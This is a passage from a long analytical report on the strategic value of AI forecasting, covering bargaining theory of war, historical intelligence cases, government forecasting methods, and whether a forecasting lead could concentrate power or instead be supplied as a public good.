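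These results also limit what outsiders can predict. With the 30/70 forecast, someone who knew everything A knew could say only that war had a 50% chance. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that if private information causes wars, explaining why a particular war began is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### What the bargaining model leaves out

A makes only one offer in the model. In real negotiations B can make counteroffers and may win some of what both sides save by avoiding war, so B could gain from sharing a forecast that shows B is strong.

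A would also have to believe B. Fearon shows that an announcement alone changes nothing, because a weak B would also claim to be strong. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia, but Germany's leaders had expected such warnings and took them for bluster. States can send more convincing signals by doing something a weaker state would avoid, such as mobilising troops, but this can increase the risk of war.

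Japan had this problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Its intelligence service was far better than Russia's, and its chief of staff estimated a 50% chance of winning if Japan attacked at once. Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to compromise. Japan could not persuade them by describing its army, since they had no reason to believe the description. Explaining its plan of attack would have made the plan less likely to work.

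AI might solve part of the problem, because two governments could agree on a forecaster, check its record and run it together on public facts. But if B added secret information about its own army, A would still not know whether it was true. B could prove some of it by admitting inspectors, and A would have good reason to offer something in return. In the 30/70 case, fighting a strong B is worth only 0.20 to A. If B could prove that it was strong, A could offer it 0.65 and keep 0.35, and both would be better off than if they fought.

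The model also treats B's chance of winning as fixed. But a better forecaster may fight better, for example by predicting where the enemy will run short of fuel. That would raise both its chance of winning and what it can demand in negotiations.

A shared forecast can't solve the problem of trust. Suppose a declining state and a rising one agree that the rising state will be much stronger in five years. The rising state could promise not to use its future strength to demand more, but nobody could hold it to that promise. The declining state may then prefer to fight while it still has a good chance. Fearon stresses that such a war can happen even though both sides agree about their relative strength, and partly because they agree. A forecaster that revealed the coming shift earlier could bring the war forward. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this argument to a race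 for superintelligent AI and treats the inability to make binding promises as a greater danger than private information.

If war would do B more harm than the prize is worth, as nuclear war usually would, B would rather accept nothing than fight, however likely it was to win. A forecast of who would win then adds little. Forecasting whether a rival would carry out its threat becomes much more valuable, because a government that knew which threats were bluffs could safely ignore those and give way to the others.

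### Reading Japan's instructions

The clearest historical example of a government that knew the least its rival would accept comes from the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, where the United States, Britain and Japan negotiated limits on their largest warships. Japan wanted 7 tons for every 10 that the United States or Britain had, and the Americans were pressing it to accept 6.

Herbert Yardley's Cipher Bureau, a secret American codebreaking office, was reading Japan's telegrams during negotiations over warship tonnage. According to *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, Tokyo sent its delegation a telegram on 28 November 1921 authorising it, if pressed, to accept 60,000 tons of warships for every 100,000 American tons, instead of 70,000. Yardley's staff had decoded it by 2 December. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes kept pressing, and Japan accepted the lower ratio about a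 week later. Yardley compared the negotiation to playing stud poker after seeing the opponent's hidden card.

Hughes was in the same position as A after A learns B's forecast. The secret telegram made Japan's answer easy to forecast. Without it, a good forecaster might have thought that Japan had, say, a 65% chance of giving way, and Hughes would have had to decide whether to risk the conference on that. The case shows what an almost certain forecast can be worth, but the Americans got theirs by breaking a code, and better reasoning about public facts might not have given them the same certainty.

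We also can't be sure how much the telegram changed. Hughes had already asked for the lower ratio and might have held out for it anyway. The NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) describes the decoded messages as "of mixed importance". Some arrived after newspapers had printed the same information, though they still helped confirm or refute the reports. The agency does credit Yardley's work with helping the negotiators bring Japan to its minimum position.

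The Americans' access didn't last. The State Department stopped paying for the bureau in 1929, and Yardley, now out of work, published its secrets in a bestselling book and apparently also sold codebreaking secrets to a foreign power. His revelations affected American codebreaking for the next decade.

### The weather on D-Day

The Allied landings in Normandy on 6 June 1944 are a better test of forecasting itself, because both sides were predicting the same weather. General Eisenhower postponed the invasion from 5 June because his forecasters expected a storm, then went ahead a day later when they expected a lull.

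The Met Office's *D-Day* attributes the Allies' success largely to weather data. The Allies had broken the German Enigma code and could read German weather reports, while German charts had almost no observations from Britain or the surrounding waters. Neither side published forecasts during the war. Governments now routinely exchange weather observations.

Hogben, one of the Allied forecasters for D-Day, recalled that the teams had heated disagreements even though they all analysed the same hundreds of observations, including the decoded German ones. *D-Day Analyses* (2014), a reconstruction by the European weather centre ECMWF, describes how two of the three teams at first forecast conditions that meant postponing the landing. The next day, two of the three forecast conditions that allowed it.

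In *Right for the Wrong Reason?*, the meteorologist Persson disputes that the Allied forecast for D-Day was especially good. According to the American Meteorological Society's summary of his research, the fair weather the forecasters expected between two storms never came, and the departing storm lingered instead. The clouds lifted, but the winds hardly eased and many soldiers were seasick. Persson considers the German forecast for that day more realistic and attributes the outcome more to luck than to skill.

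If he is right, the Germans were taken by surprise even though they had the more accurate weather forecast. They also needed to forecast how much bad weather Eisenhower would accept, and they got that wrong. A state can predict the physical conditions for an attack better than its enemy and still fail to predict the attack.

The next suitable tides were almost two weeks later. On 17 June, the Allied teams all forecast calm weather for that period, but a long, destructive storm struck instead. ECMWF thinks an invasion based on that forecast would probably have been a calamity. The Allies' advantage in data is well documented, but the same teams could have failed with the same advantage, so one successful landing can't show how much better the Allies were at forecasting. The Allies could also act on a favourable forecast only because they had more than 5,000 ships and 160,000 troops ready.

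### Publishing the warning about Ukraine

Unlike Yardley's bureau, the United States published much of what it knew before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. As RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* recounts, the Washington Post reported in December 2021 that American intelligence expected an offensive by about 175,000 troops as soon as early 2022. In January the British government revealed an alleged Russian plan to install a friendly leader in Kyiv. Jones's *Out of the Shadows* (2026) reports that American officials called the breadth and speed of the releases unprecedented.

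President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the aim of releasing intelligence on Russia's plans was "to stop a war" (The Cipher Brief, *The US Is Engaging in a Strategy to Share Intelligence on Russia*), but the releases didn't stop it. The bargaining model suggests one reason. Russia already knew its own plans, so it learned only that the Americans knew them too. The releases also did nothing to make Russia trust a settlement.

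They were more useful for informing everybody else. *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence* (Huminski, 2023) credits selected disclosures with helping to keep NATO united. According to an article in War on the Rocks, they also discredited Russian pretexts before Russia could use them. Either benefit would be hard to value in money, and both depended on publishing the forecast rather than keeping it secret.

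The warnings also did Ukraine some harm. "Operation Overshare" (*Harper's*, 2022) reports President Zelensky's complaints that they were causing panic and driving away investors. It also quotes Douglas London, a former CIA officer, who warned that a government can use the sources behind such warnings only so often before its adversaries adapt. If a published detail reveals that someone is reading a general's messages, the general will change how he sends them. A forecast based on public news does not risk exposing a secret source.

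This case mixes secrets and forecasting more than the other two. Much of the build-up was visible to anyone. Harrington (2022), in *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond*, notes that the public had an exceptionally coherent picture, partly from open sources. French and German officials could see the same troops, yet they long doubted that Putin would invade. The Americans made a better forecast, but they also had secret information about his plans, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from better judgment.

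### Opponents who choose at random

Some choices are unpredictable by design. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and otherwise the other wins. A player who chooses by tossing a fair coin wins half the time, however clever the opponent is.

Suppose an army can attack through a northern or a southern pass, and the defender can guard only one. If the attacker tosses a coin, the best AI forecaster in the world will guard the right pass half the time. If the attacker has a habit of going north 60% of the time, a defender who notices can always guard the north and stop 60% of the attacks. But once the attacker notices in turn, it can go south every time and never meet resistance. (If one pass were more valuable, the best odds would no longer be 50/50, but a defender still couldn't profit from predicting an attacker who used them.)

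People are bad at choosing randomly, so an AI forecaster might find habits they don't know they have. The advantage lasts until the opponent notices or starts using dice to make choices. An opponent can also exploit a forecaster it understands, for example by planting false reports in newspapers the system reads.

Randomising a choice hides it but doesn't hide the preparations for it. An army can pick a mountain pass at random at the last minute, but it can't assemble 175,000 troops without leaving signs. AI forecasters should therefore be more useful for interpreting preparations that take months than for predicting where a patrol will go on a given night.

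### Warnings that leaders don't act on

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel and caught it largely unprepared. Israel had seen troops massing on both fronts, and King Hussein of Jordan had warned its prime minister in late September. But Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt wouldn't attack until it had aircraft capable of striking Israel's airfields. Its analysts took the Egyptian build-up for an exercise and called war improbable. The night before the attack, a reliable source warned that it was coming, which left only hours to call up the reserves.

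A numerical forecast might have helped, because "improbable" can mean 2% or 20%. If mobilising costs a twentieth of the damage it would prevent, a government should mobilise whenever the chance of attack exceeds 5%. But if it acts on calibrated forecasts just above that threshold, about 19 of every 20 mobilisations will be unnecessary. Israel had gone on alert that spring, at considerable expense, and no war had followed. A leader who has mobilised for several false alarms may ignore the next warning, even if the forecasts were well calibrated.

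Russia also failed to fully exploit its intelligence advantages in 2022, and it lost the initiative. Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024) argue in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* that both sides had such advantages at the start of the war, but that intelligence helps only if leaders value and use it. An analyst estimating a government's lead should therefore look at the forecasts that reach its leaders and change their decisions, which may be much worse than the best ones its experts can produce.

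### From forecasts to decisions

Defence officials often call the goal decision advantage, which generally means being able to make better and faster decisions than an opponent. RAND, a research organisation that works for the American government, has worked with Metaculus to develop a method meant to improve it, called integrated strategic forecasting. The method combines scenario planning, in which officials imagine several ways the future could develop, with probabilities from a crowd of forecasters. Scenarios alone don't show which future is likely, and separate forecasts often cover questions too narrow to guide a strategy.

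The method has five steps:

1. **Scoping.** Officials choose the topic, the time horizon and the people who will use the result.
2. **Decomposition.** Experts write scenarios, identify what drives them, and look for early signals of each. They turn the signals into questions with definite answers.
3. **Mapping.** The team arranges the questions by the signals and drivers they belong to and decides which matter most.
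4. **Tracking.** Forecasters update their probabilities, and the team uses them to revise the scenarios. A surprising outcome makes it re-examine its assumptions.
5. **Briefing and repetition.** The team briefs policymakers and repeats the process in time for their next planning cycle.

For example, a ministry worried about a blockade might treat the withdrawal of shipping insurance as an early warning. Forecasters could then estimate the chance that three large insurers will suspend cover by March.

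RAND and Metaculus select questions partly by how much the answers could improve a decision. By this measure, the forecast in the harvest example is worth nothing if it never rises above 40%, because it never changes the decision. AI forecasters could make the method much cheaper by updating hundreds of such questions every day. But the method is still exploratory, and RAND and Metaculus haven't shown that governments using it make better decisions than those that don't.

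Turan, Hickman and Barrett's *Collaborative Intelligence* quotes a much larger estimate by RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny. He points out that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions of dollars, and argues that forecasting the results of strategies even one percentage point more accurately would be worth tens of billions. One per cent of several trillion dollars is tens of billions, but raising a forecast from 30% to 31% saves nothing if the government would have made the same decision anyway. Matheny's figure is plausible only if better forecasts would occasionally prevent a very expensive mistake.

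Their memo for the Federation of American Scientists also recommends training senior officials to interpret probabilities, giving them a simple way to request forecasts, and later reviewing how forecasts affected decisions. Those reviews would supply evidence that is now missing. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* warns against relying on officials to look up forecasts on their own, although that would disrupt their work the least.

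Some American agencies already collect forecasts of this kind. *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* describes how the RAND Forecasting Initiative gathered predictions for a government client, covering the South China Sea, Syria and other places where conflict might break out. The overview doesn't show whether those predictions changed a decision. RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* explains how analysts could fit forecasting into the methods they already use.

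### How well AI forecasts conflict

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) examines how leading language models analysed the early stages of that year's conflict in the Middle East. The conflict began after the models' training data ended, so they were unlikely to have memorised what happened. They often based their analysis on the two sides' incentives, fear of retaliation and material limits rather than on political rhetoric, as forecasting a crisis requires. But sensible reasoning about one war, which was still going on when the study appeared, doesn't show that a model's probabilities would be accurate across many wars.

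Models also have a weakness that matters for bargaining. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), FutureSearch's study of Claude Opus 4.6, had expert forecasters review where AI agents went wrong. According to a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI, the agents often treated a leader's stated position as a firm commitment when it was a bargaining move. Germany made the opposite mistake in 1914. A system that believed every threat would advise its government to give way too often.

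In the same summary, the best system leads the best frontier agent by 0.011 in Brier score, which corresponds to a typical disagreement of about 10 percentage points. That is close to the 40/60 forecast in the bargaining model, which earned its holder a tenth of the prize. However, the questions weren't specifically about who would win a war or how little a rival would accept.

AI may also forecast some wars worse than others, because models learn from text and some conflicts receive little coverage. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) investigates gaps in models' knowledge of different conflict zones. A state with its own reports from a poorly covered region might therefore have a larger lead there than in a widely covered one.

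No public record shows both an AI forecast that a government used in a crisis and the decision it influenced. Nor has anyone published a test in which AI forecasters and intelligence analysts with access to secrets answered the same questions about conflicts. A useful test would record the AI's forecasts twice, first with only public information and then with the analysts' secret reports as well. The difference between the AI's two scores would measure the value of the secrets, and the difference between its second score and the analysts' score would measure the value of better forecasting. Many of the questions should be conditional, such as whether a rival will fight if it receives a particular offer, because those are the forecasts that negotiators need and on which AI has so far lagged behind the best people.

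## Testing whether a forecasting lead concentrates power

A forecasting lead can bring trading profits or better negotiating terms, but neither gives a few people control over everyone else. The holder would have to use each gain to get further ahead, until nobody could stop it. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns of a future in which a few people make all the important decisions. Today's world is far from that. By the guide's figures, no country earns more than a quarter of world income, and no company earns as much as 1%.

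### The argument step by step

For a forecasting lead to concentrate power this much, five things have to be true:

1. A small group forecasts better than everyone else.
2. It keeps the lead to itself for long enough to use it.
3. The lead brings it money, better plans or advance knowledge of who will oppose it.
4. Those gains make the lead larger.
5. Nobody else can respond in time.

If any of these is false, the group may still get rich, but its forecasts won't put it in control.

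The closest published version of the argument is in *AI for AI for Epistemics*, by the research organisation Forethought, which uses "epistemics" to mean how people work out what is true, including by forecasting. Forethought is somewhat worried that whoever has the best tools for this will use them to get better financial or political results, and so stay ahead. But the paper gives this risk only one sentence. Forethought is more worried that powerful tools will mislead people without anyone noticing, and that the public will keep trusting tools that don't deserve it.

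Two other Forethought articles support parts of the argument and discuss forecasting directly. In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden expects that when AI can first automate almost all economically relevant work, frontier AI companies and governments will have the best models and algorithms, and therefore a big advantage in using AI to reason and forecast. *Design sketches* (2026) adds that if forecasts keep improving as more computing power goes into them, the rich could use the best foresight to outmanoeuvre or manipulate others, and get richer.

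Other writers discuss how AI in general could concentrate power. According to 80,000 Hours, a group could use AI to seize an institution, to become so rich that institutions no longer matter, or to stop other people from understanding what is happening. In *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, the economist Kasy (2026) argues that whoever controls data, computing power, expertise and energy decides the objectives of AI systems. He calls these inputs "the means of prediction", but he mostly refers to statistical predictions, such as whether someone will click on an advertisement, not forecasts of world events.

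These sources are less independent than they look, because Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours guide, is a researcher at Forethought, according to 80,000 Hours. Kasy comes from a different tradition and rejects one of the guide's main mechanisms, that AI will improve itself exponentially after reaching human level.

### Getting ahead and staying ahead

So far, more money hasn't guaranteed better forecasts. A hobbyist won the summer Metaculus Cup, and Cassi's scaffold around rented models matched an unreleased model from xAI. But Finnveden and Forethought are writing about a later period. Forethought expects that once AI does much of the research, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong forecasting tools quickly. A company that could run 10,000 AI researchers might test more scaffolds in a week than a hobbyist could in years. Forecasting suits automated research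 because each question that resolves gives the system a score to learn from.

A rich laboratory could therefore get well ahead in forecasting, but only if it worked on developing that ability. Finnveden can also imagine laboratories using their AI almost entirely for technical research and hardly developing its forecasting.

It's less clear that a rich forecaster gains much by spending more on each question. Suppose it runs the same system many times and averages the answers. If the random errors are independent, averaging *n* runs divides their variance by *n*. Ten runs remove 90% of it and 1,000 runs remove 99.9%, so spending 100 times as much removes only about another 10% of the original variance. Averaging also doesn't correct a mistake that every run makes. A rival who can afford ten runs therefore gets most of the benefit of averaging, though the richer forecaster may find a better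 use for its computing power, such as researching thousands of related questions.

The lead also has to last. Leads from scaffolds and unreleased models seem to last months, though secret data can preserve a lead for longer. Nine months may be enough to win a negotiation, but a group that wanted to take over a country's courts, army and press would probably need its lead for years.

### What the profits would buy

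Suppose a fund with $10 billion uses its forecasts to earn an extra 10% a year, or $1 billion. This is a generous assumption, because many markets can absorb only a little money before the advantage disappears. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together planned to invest about $725 billion that year. The fund's extra profit is about 0.14% of that. To match the four companies' average investment of about $181 billion, the fund would have to earn its extra 10% on $1.8 trillion.

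A billion dollars buys more influence in politics than in data centres. In September 2025, the only public grant programme that 80,000 Hours knew of for reducing AI-enabled power concentration was worth $4 million, although more private money was available. The fund's profit from a single year is 250 times the size of that programme. It could pay for a lot of lobbying, but many people with no forecasting lead are rich enough to do the same.

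### Why planning advice could be worth more

A government or a laboratory may gain more by using forecasts to choose its own actions. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* lists strategic planning among the abilities that senior officials could keep to themselves and use to gain power until they can stage a coup. The others include weapons development, persuasion and cyber offence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has a related concern about autonomous weapons and strategic decisions by AI. According to The Decoder, he worries most that too few people would have their "fingers on the button".

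Knowing who will resist can make an attempt to concentrate power much more likely to succeed. Suppose a president needs 51 of 100 votes for a law that would let him stay in office, and 48 legislators already support it. Another 20 are undecided, and on average they have a 30% chance of accepting a favour in return for a vote. The president can offer only three favours. If he chooses three undecided legislators at random and their decisions are independent, all three accept about 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If an AI forecaster can find three who each have a 70% chance of accepting, he wins about 34% of the time (0.7³).

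Unlike a trade, this plan doesn't need anyone to take the other side at a good price. A laboratory can also apply advice to all its spending. If better planning made $181 billion of investment just 1% more productive, the gain would be $1.8 billion, nearly twice the fund's extra profit. Nobody has measured such an improvement, and like Matheny's estimate for wars, it depends on the forecasts changing decisions.

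Forethought describes a tool that could give this kind of advice. The user enters a situation and a proposed action, and the tool identifies the main people and forces involved. Language models role-play the people, while another model decides what follows from each move. After hundreds of runs, the tool reports how often each outcome occurred and which decisions changed the outcome. A company planning a merger could use it to compare announcing the merger before and after an election.

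It is hard to know whether to trust the results. Nobody can check a scenario for 2030 until 2030, and if the referee misjudges how courts behave, every run will be unreliable. Finnveden expects developers to have plenty of data for training AI on questions about the next day's news, less for questions up to a year ahead, and none for questions beyond that. For the longest-range questions, developers will have to rely on people's judgment of the AI's reasoning. A multi-year plan to take power would depend on the forecasts that are hardest to improve or test.

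Experience with human forecasters also suggests that a modest lead doesn't transform an organisation. Finnveden guesses that forecasting methods have not spread further because, though useful, they don't let newcomers easily outcompete experienced professionals. He expects AI forecasting to spread more easily, because developers already measure AI numerically and AI will eventually have many other advantages over human experts. Much of what its users gain might then come from those other advantages rather than from better forecasts.

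### Whether the gains enlarge the lead

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the gains from a forecasting lead enlarge that lead. There is no public example of a forecaster extending its lead by reinvesting what its forecasts earned, and AI investment has diminishing returns.

Kasy cites a formula that researchers at Google DeepMind fitted to language models in 2022. It relates a model's error in predicting the next word to the number of its parameters *N* (the adjustable values inside it) and the amount of training text *D*:

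Error = *E* + *A* / *N*^0.34 + *B* / *D*^0.28

*E* is the error that would remain at any scale, and *A* and *B* are constants. Halving the other two parts of the error takes 7.7 times as many parameters and 11.9 times as much text. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the product of the two, so it would increase about 91-fold.

If one of the four companies added the fund's $1 billion to its $181 billion, it would have 0.55% more to spend. Even if the whole budget went into training one model, those two parts of the error would fall by less than 0.1%. If a rival's model had half the parameters and was trained on half the text, which takes about a quarter of the computing power, those parts would be only 27% and 21% larger. The formula describes next-word prediction, not forecasting accuracy, but it gives no reason to expect a small extra profit to produce a runaway lead.

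Kasy draws a different conclusion from the same diminishing returns. He argues that universities and other non-commercial groups can no longer compete because each improvement costs so much more than the last. Both conclusions can be true, since high costs may limit the best models to a few companies without helping the leading company pull away from the others.

Kasy also doubts that more computing power can overcome a lack of data. There is only one record of how the United States economy behaved after the 2008 financial crisis, so no algorithm can compare many such recoveries. Besides studying past cases, an AI forecaster can reason about what officials say and want. But coups and financial collapses are rare, so it would get few chances to learn from its mistakes in predicting them.

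A billion dollars would matter much more to a small forecasting startup, which could use it to buy exclusive data and hire researchers. The startup might then catch up with the large companies, but passing them would be harder because it would have to compete with their full budgets.

AI research is a stronger candidate than forecasting for a lead that reinforces itself. In its guide, 80,000 Hours argues that if a company's AI can do AI research, each better system helps build the next, and a small head start might become a large one. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that this effect may turn out to be weak. If it is strong, the company will probably also get the best forecasts, but its lead will have grown because its AI does research, even if the company never uses it for forecasting.

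### Compared with hacking and persuasion

Cyber capability acts on rivals more directly than forecasting does. 80,000 Hours describes an attacker who hacks into many military AI systems at once, then disables them or uses them in a coup. A forecaster could tell the attacker which night the army will be least prepared, but the attacker would still have to break in. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has argued that its model Claude Mythos Preview, which can find serious security weaknesses, proves that AI models are now tools of national and global strategic consequence. No forecasting system has a public record that would support a similar claim.

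Persuasion can change what opponents want. 80,000 Hours imagines a separate campaign for each member of Congress, with offers of money and expert AI help for their re-election. It doesn't know how well this would work, because people may already be good at resisting manipulation. The president with 48 votes would need forecasting to choose the three legislators and persuasion to win them over.

That example also shows why forecasting alone is probably not sufficient, since it only increases what its holder can do with the money, votes or soldiers they already have. If the president began with only 45 votes, he would have to win over six legislators. Even with six favours to offer and a 70% chance of success with each, he would get all six only 12% of the time. A politician who began with 10 votes would have no realistic chance.

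A forecasting lead doesn't replace the people who have to carry out a plan, either. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak. Large projects need many workers, and workers can refuse to take part. An AI workforce could remove this check on a small group, while the group could only learn from a forecast that its workers are likely to refuse.

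An extreme lead might be different. 80,000 Hours considers a scenario in which a group's AI is so superior that the group takes power through strategy and persuasion alone, though it calls this "even more sci-fi" than an automated military coup. Such an AI would surely forecast well, though even a forecaster at the highest of Alexander's ceilings would often be surprised. It would also have to negotiate, deceive and organise far better than its opponents.

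### Seeing a power grab coming

The same technology could help people stop a power grab. If legislators can ask how likely the president is to postpone an election, dismiss the head of the electoral commission or ignore a court, they may see a pattern before the power grab is complete.

Rose Hadshar's *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* (2026) argues that when people correctly understand their own interests, they block several of the usual routes from democracy to authoritarian rule. She wrote the note in half an hour and deliberately made only the case in favour. It uses a classification by Riedl and colleagues. The first two columns below list their four routes and examples, and the last column applies Hadshar's argument to each route.

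| Route | Examples | What an early public warning could change |
|---|---|---|
| A strong party captures the legislature | India, Turkey, Hungary | Voters can deny it a majority |
| A populist president overrides institutions by appealing to the public | Venezuela | Voters can reject the president's proposals |
| The executive takes power while opposition parties and institutions are weak | Tunisia, Brazil | Little, unless people strengthen those institutions beforehand |
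| Elites collude where parties, civil society and the state are weak | Indonesia, Guatemala | Little, if nobody outside the elite can act on it |

The argument works best for the first two routes, because both depend on votes. It assumes that concentrating power is against most people's interests, but Hadshar acknowledges that a majority might really benefit. Voters may also understand a threat to the courts and still care more about rents or crime.

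Hadshar also argues that courts and legislatures respond to public opinion. If the public could see that a better-funded Congress was in its interests, Congress would be more likely to increase its own funding. Automated forecasts could help even if only influential people used them, though she notes that the same people could misuse them.

Who has access to AI forecasting matters as much as how accurate it is. Finnveden argues that if it becomes powerful enough, it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get it at around the same time, so that each can check the others. If the government alone had good forecasts, it would know which protests to expect, while its opponents wouldn't know what those protests were likely to achieve. Giving both sides access would not make them equal, because the government would still know its own plans. Forethought accepts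 that people with private information will keep a big advantage, and that better public analysis gives them more reason to hide things.

### When the warning comes too late

Hadshar herself raises the objection that by the time everyone understands what a leader is doing, the leader may already be too strong to stop. She responds by asking why people failed to anticipate this and organise earlier, a failure that better forecasts should prevent.

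A simple calculation shows when that answer works. Suppose a successful power grab would do 100 units of harm, and resisting does 5 units of harm whether or not the threat is real. Early resistance would stop 80% of attempts, and late resistance only 5%. The expected benefit of resisting is the chance of an attempt times the chance of stopping it times 100.

| Situation | Chance of an attempt | Chance of stopping it | Expected benefit | Worth a cost of 5? |
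|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, with an ordinary forecast | 5% | 80% | 4 | No |
| Early, when a better forecaster sees danger | 20% | 80% | 16 | Yes |
| Late, when the signs are obvious | 60% | 5% | 3 | No |

With only the ordinary forecast, the legislature never has a good moment to act, because the threat looks too unlikely at first and is too strong later. The better forecaster gives a 20% chance in a fifth of these cases and 1.25% in the rest. Its average is still 5%, but it identifies the cases in which early resistance is worthwhile. Hadshar's answer therefore holds if forecasters can tell dangerous leaders from ordinary ones early enough. No public test shows whether AI can do that.

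Acting on such a forecast would also take courage. If the 20% forecast is right, four out of five of the leaders whom the legislature resists would never have tried to take power. They would protest that they had done nothing wrong, and the legislature couldn't prove otherwise. A leader with equally good forecasts could also find out which steps would trigger resistance and take smaller ones.

Opponents who agree about the danger still have to act together. Suppose 60 of 100 legislators want to defeat a bill that gives the president emergency powers, but each fears for their career if they vote against it and it passes. Each will therefore vote against it only if it seems more likely to fail than pass. If a forecaster they all trust gives the bill an 80% chance of passing, they vote for it and it passes; if the forecast is 20%, they vote against it and it fails. Either forecast would seem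 accurate afterwards, so no one could tell from the forecaster's record which one it should have published. Hadshar cites research by Singh that treats coups similarly, as contests over what everyone expects everyone else to do. Forethought thinks such effects will become serious only once people trust AI forecasters a great deal.

The supplier of a trusted forecast could also slant it. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, an American president wants to block a merger between two AI companies. A council heavily influenced by one of the companies produces economic models that predict collapse, and the president's proposal quietly fails. The supplier's track record would barely show such slanting. If a supplier moved its forecast by 20 points on one question in 100 and answered the rest honestly, its average Brier score would worsen by only about 0.0004 (0.2² / 100), far less than the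 0.01 lead of a good AI forecaster over an ordinary model.

Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* considers two possible results of this kind of manipulation. Elites might keep good information for themselves and leave everyone else confused, or their own judgment might also suffer because their AI systems would learn from the public information they had corrupted. A legislature can partly protect itself by putting the same question to a second forecaster whose owner has no interest in the answer. If the first forecaster has moved its forecast by 20 points, the two forecasts should differ clearly on the question that matters.

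## Supplying AI forecasts as a public good

Voters, courts and opposition parties can use AI forecasts to check a government only if they have access to them. For now, the first to benefit are those who can quickly profit from them. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Veniamin Veselovsky, a cofounder of Preseen, says hedge funds are normally the quickest buyers.

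A public forecasting service would most help people who now rely on their own judgment. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports scores on ForecastBench's index, which gives 50 points for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. An ordinary person's forecasts average 62.8, and the best AI forecasters reach 68.8 (Brier scores of about 0.138 and 0.097, where lower is better). Regular language models with no special tuning score just over 61, so by this measure an ordinary chatbot wouldn't give people the same help. These comparisons are rough because the people and the AI systems answered different questions.

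### Four designs

Forethought describes a design, ambient superforecasting, that would make asking about the future as easy as using a search engine. The tool would turn a vague question, such as how good British AI will be in two years, into several questions with definite answers, such as whether a British company will have one of the world's ten best models. A specialised system would forecast each one, and the tool would explain how the answers might differ from what the user wanted to know. It would also warn users about subjects where its record is weak. Forethought expects governments and companies to be the main users at first, with most other people benefiting indirectly through search results or news articles.

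A member of FutureSearch's team has proposed a more ambitious, grant-funded system in which AI agents would divide a large subject among themselves, research it continuously and store what they learned for later forecasts. In a prediction market, by contrast, a hundred traders may each read the same articles and keep their conclusions to themselves.

The proposer tested parts of this on twelve broad questions about AI, such as whether it will lead to extreme concentrations of power. Language models broke these into narrower forecasting questions, and the proposer chose the three most promising for each, 36 in all. An agent planned research for all 36, but the trial produced forecasts for only five. On a scale where 10 means ready to use and 5 means needing a lot more engineering, the proposer gave the models 9 for identifying important questions and 6.5 for forecasting. Some of the questions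 were about outdated models or had deadlines too early to be interesting. The ratings are one person's impressions of hand-picked examples, and nobody could yet score the forecasts. So the trial suggests that AI can help plan such a service, but not that its forecasts would be accurate.

A third approach is to build forecasting into ordinary chatbots. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) suggested this in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, when they released the Center for AI Safety's bot FiveThirtyNine. They also wanted to show probabilities beside news stories, so that someone reading about a bill could see how likely it was to become law. They called the bot superhuman, reporting that it was 87.7% accurate on 177 past Metaculus questions, compared with 87.0% for the crowd.

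Critics suspected that the bot's search had returned articles updated after the events. Danny Halawi, another AI researcher, ran its code on 324 newer questions and got a Brier score of 0.195, which was worse than the crowd's 0.141 and about halfway to the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 50%. One user found that the bot gave Iran a 35% chance of having a nuclear weapon before 2030 but only 30% before 2040, which is impossible because the second period includes the first. Today's AI forecasters have done well on live questions, but a new public service could still lose people's trust by claiming too much at the start.

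Chatbots are now a more realistic way to supply forecasts. In November 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimated that general models were only about six months behind specialised forecasters, and Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that the makers of ChatGPT and Claude could easily copy what forecasting startups do. Chatbot forecasts would reach people who would never visit a forecasting site. But each user would get a separate answer from a company that could charge for it, restrict it or slant it.

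Alexander also considers what to do when two people's AIs disagree. They may disagree because a developer is biased, a government requires certain answers, or the training data unintentionally slanted a model. He would have hundreds of AI agents bet on each question in a prediction market. Agents with slanted forecasts would lose money to the rest, and the market price would give everyone a shared reference that doesn't depend on trusting any one AI. He thinks this shared reference will matter more than the market's accuracy, because a good AI forecaster will be accurate enough on its own and easier to consult than a market.

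Someone could still pay to make the price misleading. Suppose the event has a 50% chance of happening, in the market where buying 1,000 contracts raises the price by one cent. Pushing the price from 50 to 70 cents takes 20,000 contracts at an average of 60 cents, so the buyer loses $2,000 on average. That is cheap for a company that wants to mislead a legislature. However, other agents can expect to earn the same $2,000 by selling until the price returns to 50 cents, and the company would then have to pay again to raise it. This correction only works if enough agents have money to bet and forecasts that don't share the company's bias.

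A market price also doesn't explain the reasoning behind a forecast, and a market can only cover questions whose answers somebody will eventually observe. A public service could use cooperating agents for most questions and reserve markets for disputed ones.

### What to open

A public service can open its answers, the reasoning behind them, the tools that produce them, or the models themselves.

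| What the service opens | What users can do | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Read a probability for free | Trust in the supplier |
| Reasoning | Check sources and spot mistakes | Someone to ask their own question |
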